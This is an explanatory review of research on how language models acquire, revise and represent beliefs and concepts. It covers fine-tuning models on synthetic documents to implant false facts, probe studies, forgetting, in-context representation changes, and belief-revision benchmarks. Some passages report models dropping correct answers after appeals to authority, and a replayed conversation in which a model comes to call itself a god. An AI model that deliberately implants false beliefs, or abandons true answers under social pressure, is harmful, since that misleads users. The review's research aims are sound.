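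Slocum and colleagues found one way to prevent a model from adopting a false fact during training. They trained it on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the model gave the true answer again. The training had changed the model's behaviour only when it was told to pretend, so a lasting change to the weights does not always change what a model believes.

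### What the probes found

A model could also learn to say something false while still representing it as false. To check this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 200 true and false statements on unrelated topics, such as whether an airline belongs in the category "company" or "plant". They applied the probe to statements about the false facts. For all but the most egregious facts, it usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false.

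That is weaker evidence of belief than it sounds, because the probe gave similar results when the fact came only from a prompt, and the models soon abandoned those facts when challenged. A probe for truth can therefore detect what a model is currently treating as true, whether or not the model will continue to do so.

A stricter test used the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used the same kind of training to teach it 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and included 20 more topics in the test on which they had not trained it. They then looked for any direction in the model's activations that separated true statements from false ones across all 60 topics, repeatedly training a probe on 59 topics and testing it on the remaining one. They included the 20 true facts so that the probe could not succeed just by recognising what the model had recently learned from synthetic documents.

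This probe identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. When the researchers trained the probe without the 20 true facts, it identified more of the false facts about earlier events but still largely missed two. Activations for the most plausible false facts therefore seem very similar to those for real knowledge, while activations for the less plausible ones remain different.

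The difference need not mean that the model disbelieves the less plausible facts. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into features and found some for false statements, some for impossible scenarios (such as what would happen if someone tied a helium balloon to an elephant), and some that distinguished the normal from the unusual. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may partly have been detecting how people write about unexpected discoveries.

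These probes have a more basic limitation for studying conceptual change. They measure one property of whole statements, and a statement's classification can change from false to true without any change in the concepts it contains. To find a change in the model's concept of gravity, researchers would have to study how the model relates gravity to mass, distance and orbits.

### Damage to unrelated knowledge

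Ideally, a model that learned a new fact would change only the beliefs that depend on it. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that contradictions can do far wider damage. The researchers trained language models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 more. In one condition, the later facts were new, such as the fact that someone called Sylvan Myrthil speaks Sylvan as his mother tongue. In the other, they contradicted something the model had already learned.

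Training on new facts left most of the original ones intact, but training on contradicting facts destroyed much of the models' recall, even of unrelated facts. Nobody would expect a child who learns that a whale is not a fish to forget other things she knows. The models' recall suffered both when the researchers trained all the weights and when they used LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

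Clemente and colleagues tried to protect the old facts by limiting which parts of the network could change. Avoiding the parts that had changed most in earlier training helped when the later facts were new, but no choice of parts solved the problem when the later facts contradicted the old ones. Two weight-editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, also performed poorly. A simple classifier could tell whether a statement was familiar, new or contradictory from the model's activations and the weight changes the statement would cause. Ordinary training has no step that uses this information.

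The researchers contrast this with how people dealt with the news that Pluto was no longer a planet. Most people remember that astronomers used to call Pluto a planet, and that the definition has changed. Fine-tuning a model on a bare contradiction gives it no such history and only teaches it to end the same sentence differently.

Some of the damage might come from how much the weights must change to overcome an old answer, rather than from the contradiction itself. When Clemente and colleagues trained all the weights, contradicting facts took twice as many passes through the data to learn as new ones did. More training usually moves the weights further, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting.

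Their models were also old and mostly small. They used two versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. O'Neill and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 confirm that forgetting is still a serious problem in newer models. They taught a four-billion-parameter model 20 invented facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when they taught every fact as a repeated statement, and 46% when they used varied examples. On a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

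O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples help because they fix each fact more firmly. They taught a model one fact followed by ten others, and separately varied how they taught the first fact and how they taught the later ones. They repeated this for 24 different first facts. The table shows how often the model still answered questions about the first fact correctly.

| How they taught the first fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts through varied examples |
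|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The way the first fact was taught made no clear difference, but the way later facts were taught did, so varied examples must help mainly by doing less damage to what the model already knows. Even so, after 20 facts taught this way, the model's score on a general test of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions fell from 81% to 62%.

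Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this, so the size of the change may explain the result here too. Most of their facts conflicted with general knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions do more harm than other new facts in current models. A model that no longer answers a question may also still have some trace of the fact in its weights.

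The losses in Clemente and colleagues' models are forgetting, although such losses might look like a restructuring of concepts because they change many of a model's answers together. A restructuring should leave the learner with new relations among concepts that help it explain or predict something. These models gained a thousand unconnected answers while losing others.

Another side effect of training on documents is that a model can bring up their subject too readily. One of Slocum and colleagues' false facts concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and a model trained on it mentioned the drug when someone asked what to consider before choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this problem by adding ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a special tag, so that the model learned to bring up the subject after the tag rather than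 everywhere. Without such precautions, a fact can turn up in distant contexts because training has made its subject too prominent, not because the model has inferred that it is relevant.

### Teaching a model an exception to a rule

Learning an exception to a rule is closer to conceptual change than learning a replacement fact, because the learner has to divide a group it had treated as one. *Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes this in terms of "lifting" and "shattering". A model lifts when it handles many cases through one shared structure, and shatters when it refines that structure into more specific subtypes. The paper reports that models often lift too early and then have trouble shattering when the data contain rules with exceptions.

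Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem with whole numbers. In the first stage, they fine-tuned models to label even numbers and multiples of 5 "positive" and multiples of 3 "negative". They left out all multiples of 4. In the second stage, they introduced multiples of 4 with the label "negative", and mixed in earlier examples with their original labels. A model now had to call 16 negative while continuing to call 14 positive. (To keep the groups separate, they excluded most numbers that belong to more than one, such as 10.)

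After the first stage, the models generally labelled multiples of 4 positive, like other even numbers. This is a natural guess, but a careful learner might have hesitated, because none of the eight even numbers in the training examples was a multiple of 4. Half of all even numbers are multiples of 4, so a random sample of eight would have only about a 1 in 256 chance of containing none. As with "fep" and the Dalmatians, what is missing from the examples is evidence, so "too early" seems a fair description of the models' lifting.

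In the second stage, most models quickly learned to label multiples of 4 "negative". But they also began to mislabel other even numbers, although the training examples still included some of these with the right label. Accuracy on these numbers then partly recovered. The drop in accuracy was usually smaller for multiples of 5, which were also labelled "positive", than for the other even numbers, which belonged to the same group as the exception. The models were therefore not simply becoming more inclined to answer "negative".

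Park and Choi explain why this should happen if the model uses a shared component for all even numbers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component pushes towards "positive" with a strength of 2, and that 14 activates it at 0.9 and 16 at 0.8. It then contributes 1.8 to the answer for 14 and 1.6 to the answer for 16. If training on 16 reverses the strength to −2, the contributions become −1.8 and −1.6, so the answer for 14 shifts by 3.6 and the answer for 16 by 3.2, although only the answer for 16 needed to change.

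They prove that the two shifts can differ by no more than this amount:

(gap in activation before × strength before) + (gap in activation after × strength after)

In the example, this is 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.4, which is the difference between 3.6 and 3.2. As long as 14 and 16 activate the component almost equally, changing its strength can't correct one without affecting the other. To correct only one, the network has to activate the component differently for the two numbers, develop another component for multiples of 4, or compensate elsewhere.

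Park and Choi looked for such a separation by comparing activations for the different groups in five models. In the first stage, activations for multiples of 4 generally became closer to those for other even numbers, relative to the distances between these groups and the multiples of 3 and 5. When the second stage began, this relative closeness declined in all five models, as would be expected if they were differentiating the two groups of even numbers. But Park and Choi measured distances without intervening on the activations, so they haven't shown that the models used a shared component or that it split.

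The separation was also incomplete. At the end of training, average accuracy over the four groups was between 65% and 90% in seven models from three families, compared with about 50% for guessing. Larger models were not consistently better. These models usually finished with higher accuracy if they learned the broad rule first and the exception later than if they trained on all the final labels from the start. The temporary errors may therefore be part of a useful way to learn, much as simple networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. However, when Park and Choi used LoRA, models from another family, OLMo, did better without the first stage.

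This is much more like the way the magnetism model came to separate magnets from iron than the way a child comes to separate weight from density. A language model can tell multiples of 4 from other even numbers before the experiment begins, so it only has to learn that the distinction matters for an arbitrary label. It also keeps the concept of an even number, whereas a child who has separated weight from density has no further use for her old concept of "heavy".

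## How a prompt can rearrange a language model's concepts

A prompt can give familiar words new relations while a model's weights stay the same. If someone tells a language model that Monday now comes straight after Wednesday, it has to answer against an order that appeared countless times in its training data. Researchers have looked inside models during such prompts to find out whether the activations for the words take on the new arrangement or only the answers change. (A prompt can also change which statements a model represents as true, but that need not alter how the concepts in them are related.)

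### Words on a hidden grid

In an *ICLR* paper, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave the model, Llama 3.1 8B, only a random walk, which is a list of words produced by starting somewhere on the grid and repeatedly stepping to a neighbouring square. The model had to predict a word that could come next.

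The researchers averaged the model's activations for each word over the most recent part of the walk. They plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most (the first two principal components). After a long enough walk, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

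To measure the match without relying on a plot, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

energy = the sum of A(i,j) × (distance between the activations for words i and j)²

A(i,j) is 1 if the two words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, so the energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It would also be low if all the words had the same activations. To rule this out, the researchers standardised the activations and got similar, though noisier, results.

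The energy fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues conclude that the model works out the structure first and then uses it to predict. As a partial test, they changed the activations for the current word so that its position along the first two components matched another word's. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Adjusting three components raised this to 68%.

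Unlike the words on the grid, the days of the week are strongly related to begin with. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days into a new ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours from it. The usual week still appeared in the first two components, which accounted for more of the variation among the activations, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. After enough examples, the model's answers nevertheless came to follow the new ring rather than the usual week.

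### Whether copying would be enough

A model can do the grid task without a map by copying from earlier in the walk. If "bird" came after "apple" before, the two words must be neighbours, so the model can safely predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Language models are known to copy in this way using attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads add information about the previous word to the current one. Others, called induction heads, use this information to find what followed the current word last time. Together, the two kinds of head form an induction circuit.

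Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that these circuits explain both the answers and the grid. The model normally put about 90% of its probability on valid next words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-word heads reduced it to about 30%. Disabling 32 other heads, chosen at random, left it at about 85%.

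The grid survived the loss of the induction heads but not of the previous-word heads. Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the way the previous-word heads mix words. In a random walk, the word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so the average activations for "apple" contain a little of each neighbour, and vice versa. To check that this could produce a grid, he gave each word a random list of numbers and added the average of its neighbours' lists. When plotted, the results formed a clear grid without any learning.

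This is a strong objection to the claim that the map produces the answers, because a model without its induction heads still had the map and did badly. Park and colleagues' test of moving a word's activations doesn't settle the matter, because if the change made the induction circuit process "apple" as "sand", the circuit would retrieve words that had followed "sand". However, mixing happens from the start of the walk, and the grid appears only after many words. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) gives a mathematical theory that may help explain this delay. In the theory, representations settle gradually over both the length of the context and the layers of the network, which also explains why the map is right overall but distorted locally.

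In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) think that models both copy and infer structure. They alternated stretches of walks on a grid and on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. When the two walks were equally common, they could recover both shapes from separate sets of directions in the activations, whereas they would expect copying to produce a single blend. They also copied activations from a prompt about one shape into a prompt about the other, which raised the model's scores for neighbours that had never appeared together in the second prompt. But those neighbours had almost certainly appeared together in the first prompt, so the copied activations may have contained a prediction that an induction circuit had already made.

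### A stated order of the week

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, gave models a rule instead of examples. Their prompt said that the calendar had been redefined and that only the listed order was valid, then gave a shuffled list of the seven days and asked questions such as what comes two steps after Monday. They measured how well the model's activations matched an order as follows:

1. For each day, average the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, over 36 differently worded questions.
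2. Subtract the average for all seven days, to remove what they have in common.
3. For each of the 21 pairs of days, calculate 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their activations. This is small when the two point in similar directions.
4. Rank the pairs by this number and by how far apart the days are around the ring, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

If two days are at positions i and j in the list, their distance around the ring is the smaller of |i − j| and 7 − |i − j|. A score near 0 means the activations don't reflect the order. The highest possible score is about 0.94 rather than 1, because the ring has only three different distances and the activations will generally have 21.

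In the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google, the average score over ten shuffled orders was 0.87 for the new order and −0.03 for the usual one. The new order also scored higher when the prompt only mentioned a day or included it in a short story, so the questions about steps didn't create the arrangement. This is a change in relations, since the activations for all seven days moved together to fit the new order.

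A rule could also change the kind of shape the days made. When David and Fomin told the model that the days formed a family tree, with one day the parent of two others and so on, the ring disappeared and the days separated by generation, an arrangement that scored 0.67. The evidence for the tree's separate branches was weaker, so the researchers don't claim that the activations reproduce the whole tree.

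They then used activation patching to test whether the model used the new order. Suppose a question asks what comes one step after Monday. Partway through the network, they replaced the activations for "Monday" with those for, say, "Thursday" from the same context. The model then always named the day after Thursday in the new order. When the prompt kept the usual calendar, the same replacement made it answer "Friday". Random activations of the same size had no such effect.

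This shows that the model combines the day in the question with the order in the prompt. David and Fomin acknowledge that it doesn't show the model uses the ring of activations to do so. A model that found "Thursday" in the list and copied the next entry would give the same answers.

Questions about a day several steps ahead better test whether the model can use the new order in cases that the prompt doesn't spell out. Gemma 31B was always right about the next day. But on questions of one to six steps, it was right only 57% of the time when it had to answer at once, while it remained near perfect on the usual week. It reached 100% when it worked through the steps one by one. The model could apparently find a day several steps ahead directly in the order it had learned in training, but had to go through the prompt's order day by day.

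Smaller models gave mixed results. The table shows scores for some Gemma models and for Qwen 3.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

| Model | Days: usual order | Days: new order | Months: usual order | Months: new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | −0.03 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 12B | −0.03 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Gemma E2B | −0.06 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 27B | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
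| Qwen 9B | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 4B | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Qwen 9B kept the usual week but largely adopted a new order of months, and Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.08 for the new order of days. Even the smallest Gemma model formed a rough version of the new week, but it failed half of the patching test because its answers followed the replaced day under the new order but never under the usual one. Only the three largest models in the table passed both halves cleanly.

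### Why the weekday results differ

Park and colleagues found that the usual order of the week stayed dominant, while David and Fomin found that it almost vanished. One difference is that a rule explicitly states that the normal order no longer applies, whereas the model has to infer this from a list of examples, each of which is only weak evidence against a very familiar order.

Park and colleagues also read the activations at the words for the days, while David and Fomin read them at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin looked at the word for the day as well, they found that the activations there still reflected the usual order, and that the new order became dominant by the end of the sentence. So even when the prompt states a rule, a researcher who looked only at the word would conclude that the usual order had remained dominant.

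The choice of model matters too. Park and colleagues' main weekday result came from Llama 3.1 8B, and the model that failed to form the new order in David and Fomin's study was an instruction-tuned version of it. Neither study gave a large model examples and read its activations at the end of the prompt, so the effect of stating a rule remains uncertain. The best-supported explanation is where the activations were read, because changing that changed the result within a single model and prompt.

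If the place matters this much, the activations at the end of a prompt may represent something other than the concept of a day. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models short lists of facts, such as that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, and asked about one of them. After the question, the activations mainly encoded whether the relevant fact was first, second, third or fourth in the list. Zhou calculated the average difference in activations between questions about facts in different positions, such as first and second. Adding these differences to the activations for lists with new names and foods made Qwen2.5 7B answer from the intended fact 84% of the time.

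Zhou didn't test reordered weeks, but the result suggests another explanation for the ring. In most of David and Fomin's prompts, a day's place in the new week was also its place in a list. The activations might encode where to look in the prompt, and Monday's relations to the other days would then have changed much less than the score suggests. The generations of the family tree still separated when David and Fomin shuffled the lines that described it, which partly answers this objection. But when they listed the days without saying that the last led back to the first, the two ends of the ring stayed about twice as far apart as neighbouring days. The days' places in the list could explain that result as well as a new concept of the week could.

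### A map the model can hardly use

A new concept should be useful beyond the task in which it was learned. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Michael Lepori and colleagues tested this with the grid of words. They confirmed that four open models formed the map, then asked the models to use it for a different task.

The simplest change was to put the walk in the user's message and ask for the next word in a separate reply. The models did well when they could continue the walk directly, but struggled when a few formatting tokens came between the walk and the answer. The map was at least as accurate with those tokens, so the models had still formed it.

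In a harder task, the prompt gave a walk and then several pairs of words that followed a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. The model had to apply the rule to a new word. Words two squares apart never appear next to each other in a walk, so the model couldn't copy the answer. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40% both for moving two squares down and for moving one.

Even 40% may overstate how much the models used the map. For the one-square rule, guessing any neighbour from the walk would be right 33% of the time. For the two-square rule, the grid has only eight valid pairs, and each of the 16 words appears in exactly one of them. The prompt gave six pairs, which left four words, including the one in the question. A model that picked at random from the other three would also be right a third of the time.

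The rule was not the models' only difficulty, because some scored above 75% on the smaller grid when Lepori and colleagues replaced the walk with a list of each word's coordinates. The map also became less accurate in the part of the prompt that gave the pairs, where the task required it. In this task, the map largely failed the test of whether a network uses a representation.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out their working before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so their main difficulty was working out the layout from the walk in a form they could use. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores don't show what the best current models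 can do.

Whether models use these representations also depends on the prompt. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the problem. Each example had its own walk, pairs and answer, and its words were in different places on the grid, so the model couldn't copy the layout from one example to the next. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested.

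A probe could recover the map of the final problem equally well with or without the worked examples, so the examples didn't improve the map. But they moved it to a different set of directions in the activations, almost at right angles to the original ones. Removing the map also did more damage, compared with removing random directions, when the prompt included worked examples, so the models were relying on it more. This is good evidence that a model can have a map it isn't using and begin to use it without further training. The readout experiments on Pythia showed a similar gap during training, when the model could represent a plural subject before it could choose the right verb. The results with worked examples don't prove that the map became useful because it moved, and some of the improvement may have come from learning to rule out words that had already appeared in the pairs.

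### Pairs of words that grow apart

Some prompts that link two words make a model's activations for those words less alike. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated a pair of tokens many times, as in "A B A B A", and tested whether the model predicted B next. They used six open models and chose pairs that ranged widely in initial similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two tokens' last-layer activations.

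The models learned the pairs within three to eight repetitions, reaching 90% to 100% accuracy. Once accuracy was stable, pairs that started with a similarity below about 0.5 had become more alike. Pairs that started between 0.55 and 0.75 had become less alike, and those that started above 0.75 had changed little on average. Neuroscientists have proposed the same U-shaped pattern for human memory. In one study, people repeatedly saw pairs of images, and moderately similar pairs became more distinct in part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory.

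Kolling and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep the right answer distinct from its competitors, the other tokens that could have followed A. For each pair, they measured how similar B was to 1,000 of these competitors. The more B resembled them, the more A and B moved apart, or the less they moved together. Very similar pairs had seemed stable because the average hid a difference among them. These pairs moved apart when B had many close competitors and stayed about the same when it had few.

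This is differentiation in the neuroscientists' sense but not in Carey's, because the model could already tell the two tokens apart. The measurements came from the last layer, where activations mostly determine the next token. After many repetitions, each token's activations prepare the model to produce the other token. The similarity between their activations could change for this reason alone, with no change in how the model represents either token's meaning. The researchers chose the pairs by their activations, not their meanings, so the main results can't show what would happen to concepts that people confuse.

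### How long the new arrangement lasts

None of these prompts changed any model weights, so the new relations last only while the text that defines them is in the prompt. In a new conversation without that text, the model will again treat Wednesday as the day after Tuesday.

Even within one prompt, the new arrangement can fade despite more text that supports it. In some of Lepori and colleagues' models, the match between activations and the hidden layout improved early in the prompt, then got worse with more examples. Two of Kolling and colleagues' six models eventually became less accurate at predicting a pair they had learned, one of them after only 40 repetitions.

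Prompts are also limited in what they can create. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) considers all the pairs of situations that a model with fixed weights can tell apart under at least one prompt. No prompt can add a pair to this set, because any pair the model can tell apart with that prompt is already in it. Like Perfors's point about latent hypothesis spaces, this is true by definition and leaves open how large the set is. It does mean that if no prompt can get a model to distinguish two situations, only a change to the model can.

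The experiments with grids and weeks don't test this limit. The models already represented each word separately, and their training text contained many rings, grids and family trees. Each prompt put familiar items into a familiar kind of structure, as when a teacher asks a class to pretend that the week begins on Wednesday. A six-year-old can do this with the concepts she has, but asking her to pretend won't teach her to distinguish weight from density.

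## What language models do when a conversation contradicts them

A prompt can rearrange a model's concepts, and it can also contradict what the model has learned. A user may insist that a right answer is wrong, or correct something from earlier in the conversation. To judge how a model responds, researchers need a standard for how much a reasonable learner would change its beliefs. Bayes' rule provides one for degrees of belief, and logicians have another for beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't.

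### The AGM rules

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant logical theory in 1985, and philosophers call it AGM after their initials. Suppose a girl believes that all fish have gills, that whales are fish and that Paris is the capital of France. It follows that whales have gills, so the theory counts this as one of her beliefs too. She then learns that whales don't have gills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic rules, or postulates, for what she should believe next:

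- Closure: she believes whatever follows from her beliefs.
- Success: she accepts the new information.
- Consistency: her beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- Inclusion: she adds nothing beyond what follows from her old beliefs and the new information together.
- Vacuity: if the new information contradicts none of her beliefs, she keeps them all.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent statements have the same effect, however they are worded.

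The girl therefore has to give up either "all fish have gills" or "whales are fish", and the postulates don't determine which. Gärdenfors proposed that people should keep the beliefs that explain the most, which favours keeping the general law and deciding that whales aren't fish.

Success is the most disputed postulate because it requires the girl to accept any new information, however implausible. The rules also place surprisingly few limits on forgetting. A person who responded to every contradiction by dropping all her old beliefs and keeping only the new information and its consequences would satisfy all six. The girl could therefore give up her belief about Paris without breaking any of them, though logicians have proposed further rules that would prevent this.

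AGM doesn't cover conceptual change because it represents beliefs as sentences in a formal language that revision doesn't change. A six-year-old who doesn't yet distinguish weight from density can't add a sentence about density. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued that such theories can model only the two mildest kinds of change in science, adding an instance ("that blob in the distance is a whale") and adding a rule ("whales eat sardines"). They can't model changes that reorganise a whole hierarchy, as when Darwin reclassified humans as animals.

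*Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) presents a system that revises networks of concepts instead of sets of sentences. It can represent all of Thagard's kinds of conceptual change except the most radical, in which the principle of classification changes, as when Darwin began to classify species by their evolution instead of their form. But the system receives new concepts as part of its input, so it models how to fit a concept into the network without explaining how a learner could come to have it.

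### Changing too little and changing too much

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tested seven language models on 2,400 artificial reasoning problems. The models usually accepted the new information and avoided contradicting themselves, but they regularly changed more than necessary and dropped unrelated beliefs. When one revision followed another, they also held on to information that the problem had withdrawn. Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions, but their performance declined faster over a series of revisions.

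Dropping unrelated beliefs is clearly a fault, but it doesn't violate the six basic postulates, as the example of the forgetful person above shows. A high score for Success also doesn't necessarily mean that a model revises its beliefs well, because a model that accepts every statement will get a perfect score, and in a real conversation the user may be wrong.

A model can fail to revise a conclusion when it should, or revise one when it shouldn't, and correcting one fault can make the other worse. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) found that models that were good at updating often did worse on problems that called for no update. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models can move too far towards certainty when estimating probabilities from a series of coin tosses.

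Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately with a benchmark called BeliefTrack, in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*. In one of its tasks, a model is given a list of candidate rules and has to work out which of them could be the hidden rule. Suppose the candidates are that three numbers are in increasing order, that they add up to more than 10, and that the largest is at most 5 more than the smallest. The model is told that 3, 8, 1 breaks the hidden rule, which excludes the second candidate because the numbers add up to 12. It is then told that −1, 7, 8 fits, which excludes the third because 8 is 9 more than −1, so only the first is left.

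If the user next says that 2, 5, 9 fits, the model's answer should stay the same. But if the user then corrects the first piece of evidence and says that 3, 8, 1 fits after all, the model has to drop the rule about rising numbers and return to the one about the sum. In the benchmark's other task, the model uses instrument readings to narrow down the possible faults in an electrical circuit.

The researchers also added remarks irrelevant to the evidence, such as appeals to authority. The table shows how often Qwen3.5 9B failed before and after training that rewarded it for giving the right set of rules.

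| Failure | Rules, before training | Rules, after | Circuits, before training | Circuits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer when nothing should change | 47% | 6% | 43% | 20% |
| Wrong answer after a correction | 60% | 8% | 63% | 21% |
| Right answer lost after an irrelevant remark | 84% | 19% | 95% | 35% |

These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues ran each problem three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. If the runs were independent and equally likely to fail, a 47% failure rate would mean that each run had about a 19% chance of failing. The first two rows also count a model that never found the right rule as failing to keep it, so they mix poor updating with poor reasoning.

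The last row is better evidence that models change their answers without reason, because the model had to answer correctly when the remark was absent. Some of these failures could be chance differences between runs, but if the remarks had no effect, chance could produce a rate of at most about 58%, well below the 84% and 95% in the table. Appeals to authority lowered performance the most.

Telling the model to keep track of the valid evidence hardly helped, and on the rules task, failures after a correction rose from 60% to 69%. Training worked much better. The model in the table was trained only on the rules task, with no irrelevant remarks, yet it also improved on circuits and became harder to distract. It seems to have learned something general about following evidence.

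Xu and colleagues also asked models to rank all the candidates at each turn. After a correction, the candidate that should have come back often stayed near the bottom, so in those cases the failure was in the ranking as well as the answer. In other cases, a model ranked the right candidate first but still left it out of its answer.

Larger models were also unreliable in a pilot study of 135 rules problems that included irrelevant remarks. Qwen3.5-Plus made errors on 47%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 32% and GPT-5.2 on 20%. These results concern belief revision, because the problems listed every candidate in advance.

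### A direction for factuality

Outside such puzzles, it's harder to know what a model should believe, so researchers often just record how its answers change. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's beliefs by what it states and which actions it chooses. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion, and models' choices of action shifted in line with their statements. But statements and actions can also change without a change in belief, as an actor's do when he plays a part.

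In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. The correct answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the model's activations at the answer. They then trained a probe on these activations and found a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

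To summarise how well the direction works, they calculate a margin:

margin = the sum, over all questions, of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

The score measures how strongly the probe classifies an answer as factual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, the question adds −3, and the probe classifies the false answer as factual.

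The researchers produced this reversal with a simple prompt that told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a couple of examples of false answers. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 12%, as the game required, and the margin turned negative. The probe had apparently learned to detect the expected answer, which in ordinary conversation is nearly always the true one. So the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions to find a direction that tracked the facts in both.

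They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and ends by calling itself a god. Throughout both conversations, the new probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts, but it reversed for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's own answers followed a similar pattern.

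| Questions about | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The results about a model's experience are harder to interpret than those about chakras, because people disagree about what counts as a factual answer to a question about a model's experience.

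The reversal was similar when the model wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and almost absent in the 4-billion one, although this may just be because the smallest model was worse at following the conversation.

Fiction had much less effect. When a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model reading it, changed the margin somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. Both the stories and the conversations put false claims in the model's context, but the presence of those claims mattered less than whether the model appeared to have asserted them itself.

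### Movement through a space of beliefs

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) describes more generally how text changes a model's state. It starts from the idea, which Gärdenfors developed after co-founding AGM, that concepts are regions of a space in which similar concepts are close together. It treats a belief as a probability distribution over that space, which shifts as the model reads.

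In this account, the probability of an answer is:

P(answer | text) = the sum, over every concept, of P(answer | concept, text) × P(concept | text)

As the text continues, the model applies Bayes' rule to the concepts it already has, giving more weight to some and less to others.

The researchers tested the idea on stories. After each sentence, they asked a model to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10, and together the six ratings traced a path as the story went on. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them.

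A probe could predict the ratings from the model's activations as it read, before anyone had mentioned the emotions. The distances between emotions in the ratings also correlated at 0.92 with their distances in the activations. For genres the correlation was 0.89, while an arbitrary set of concepts had no such clear structure. When Bigelow and colleagues added a direction for happiness to the activations, the story's path shifted towards the happy part of the space, so these representations affect the ratings.

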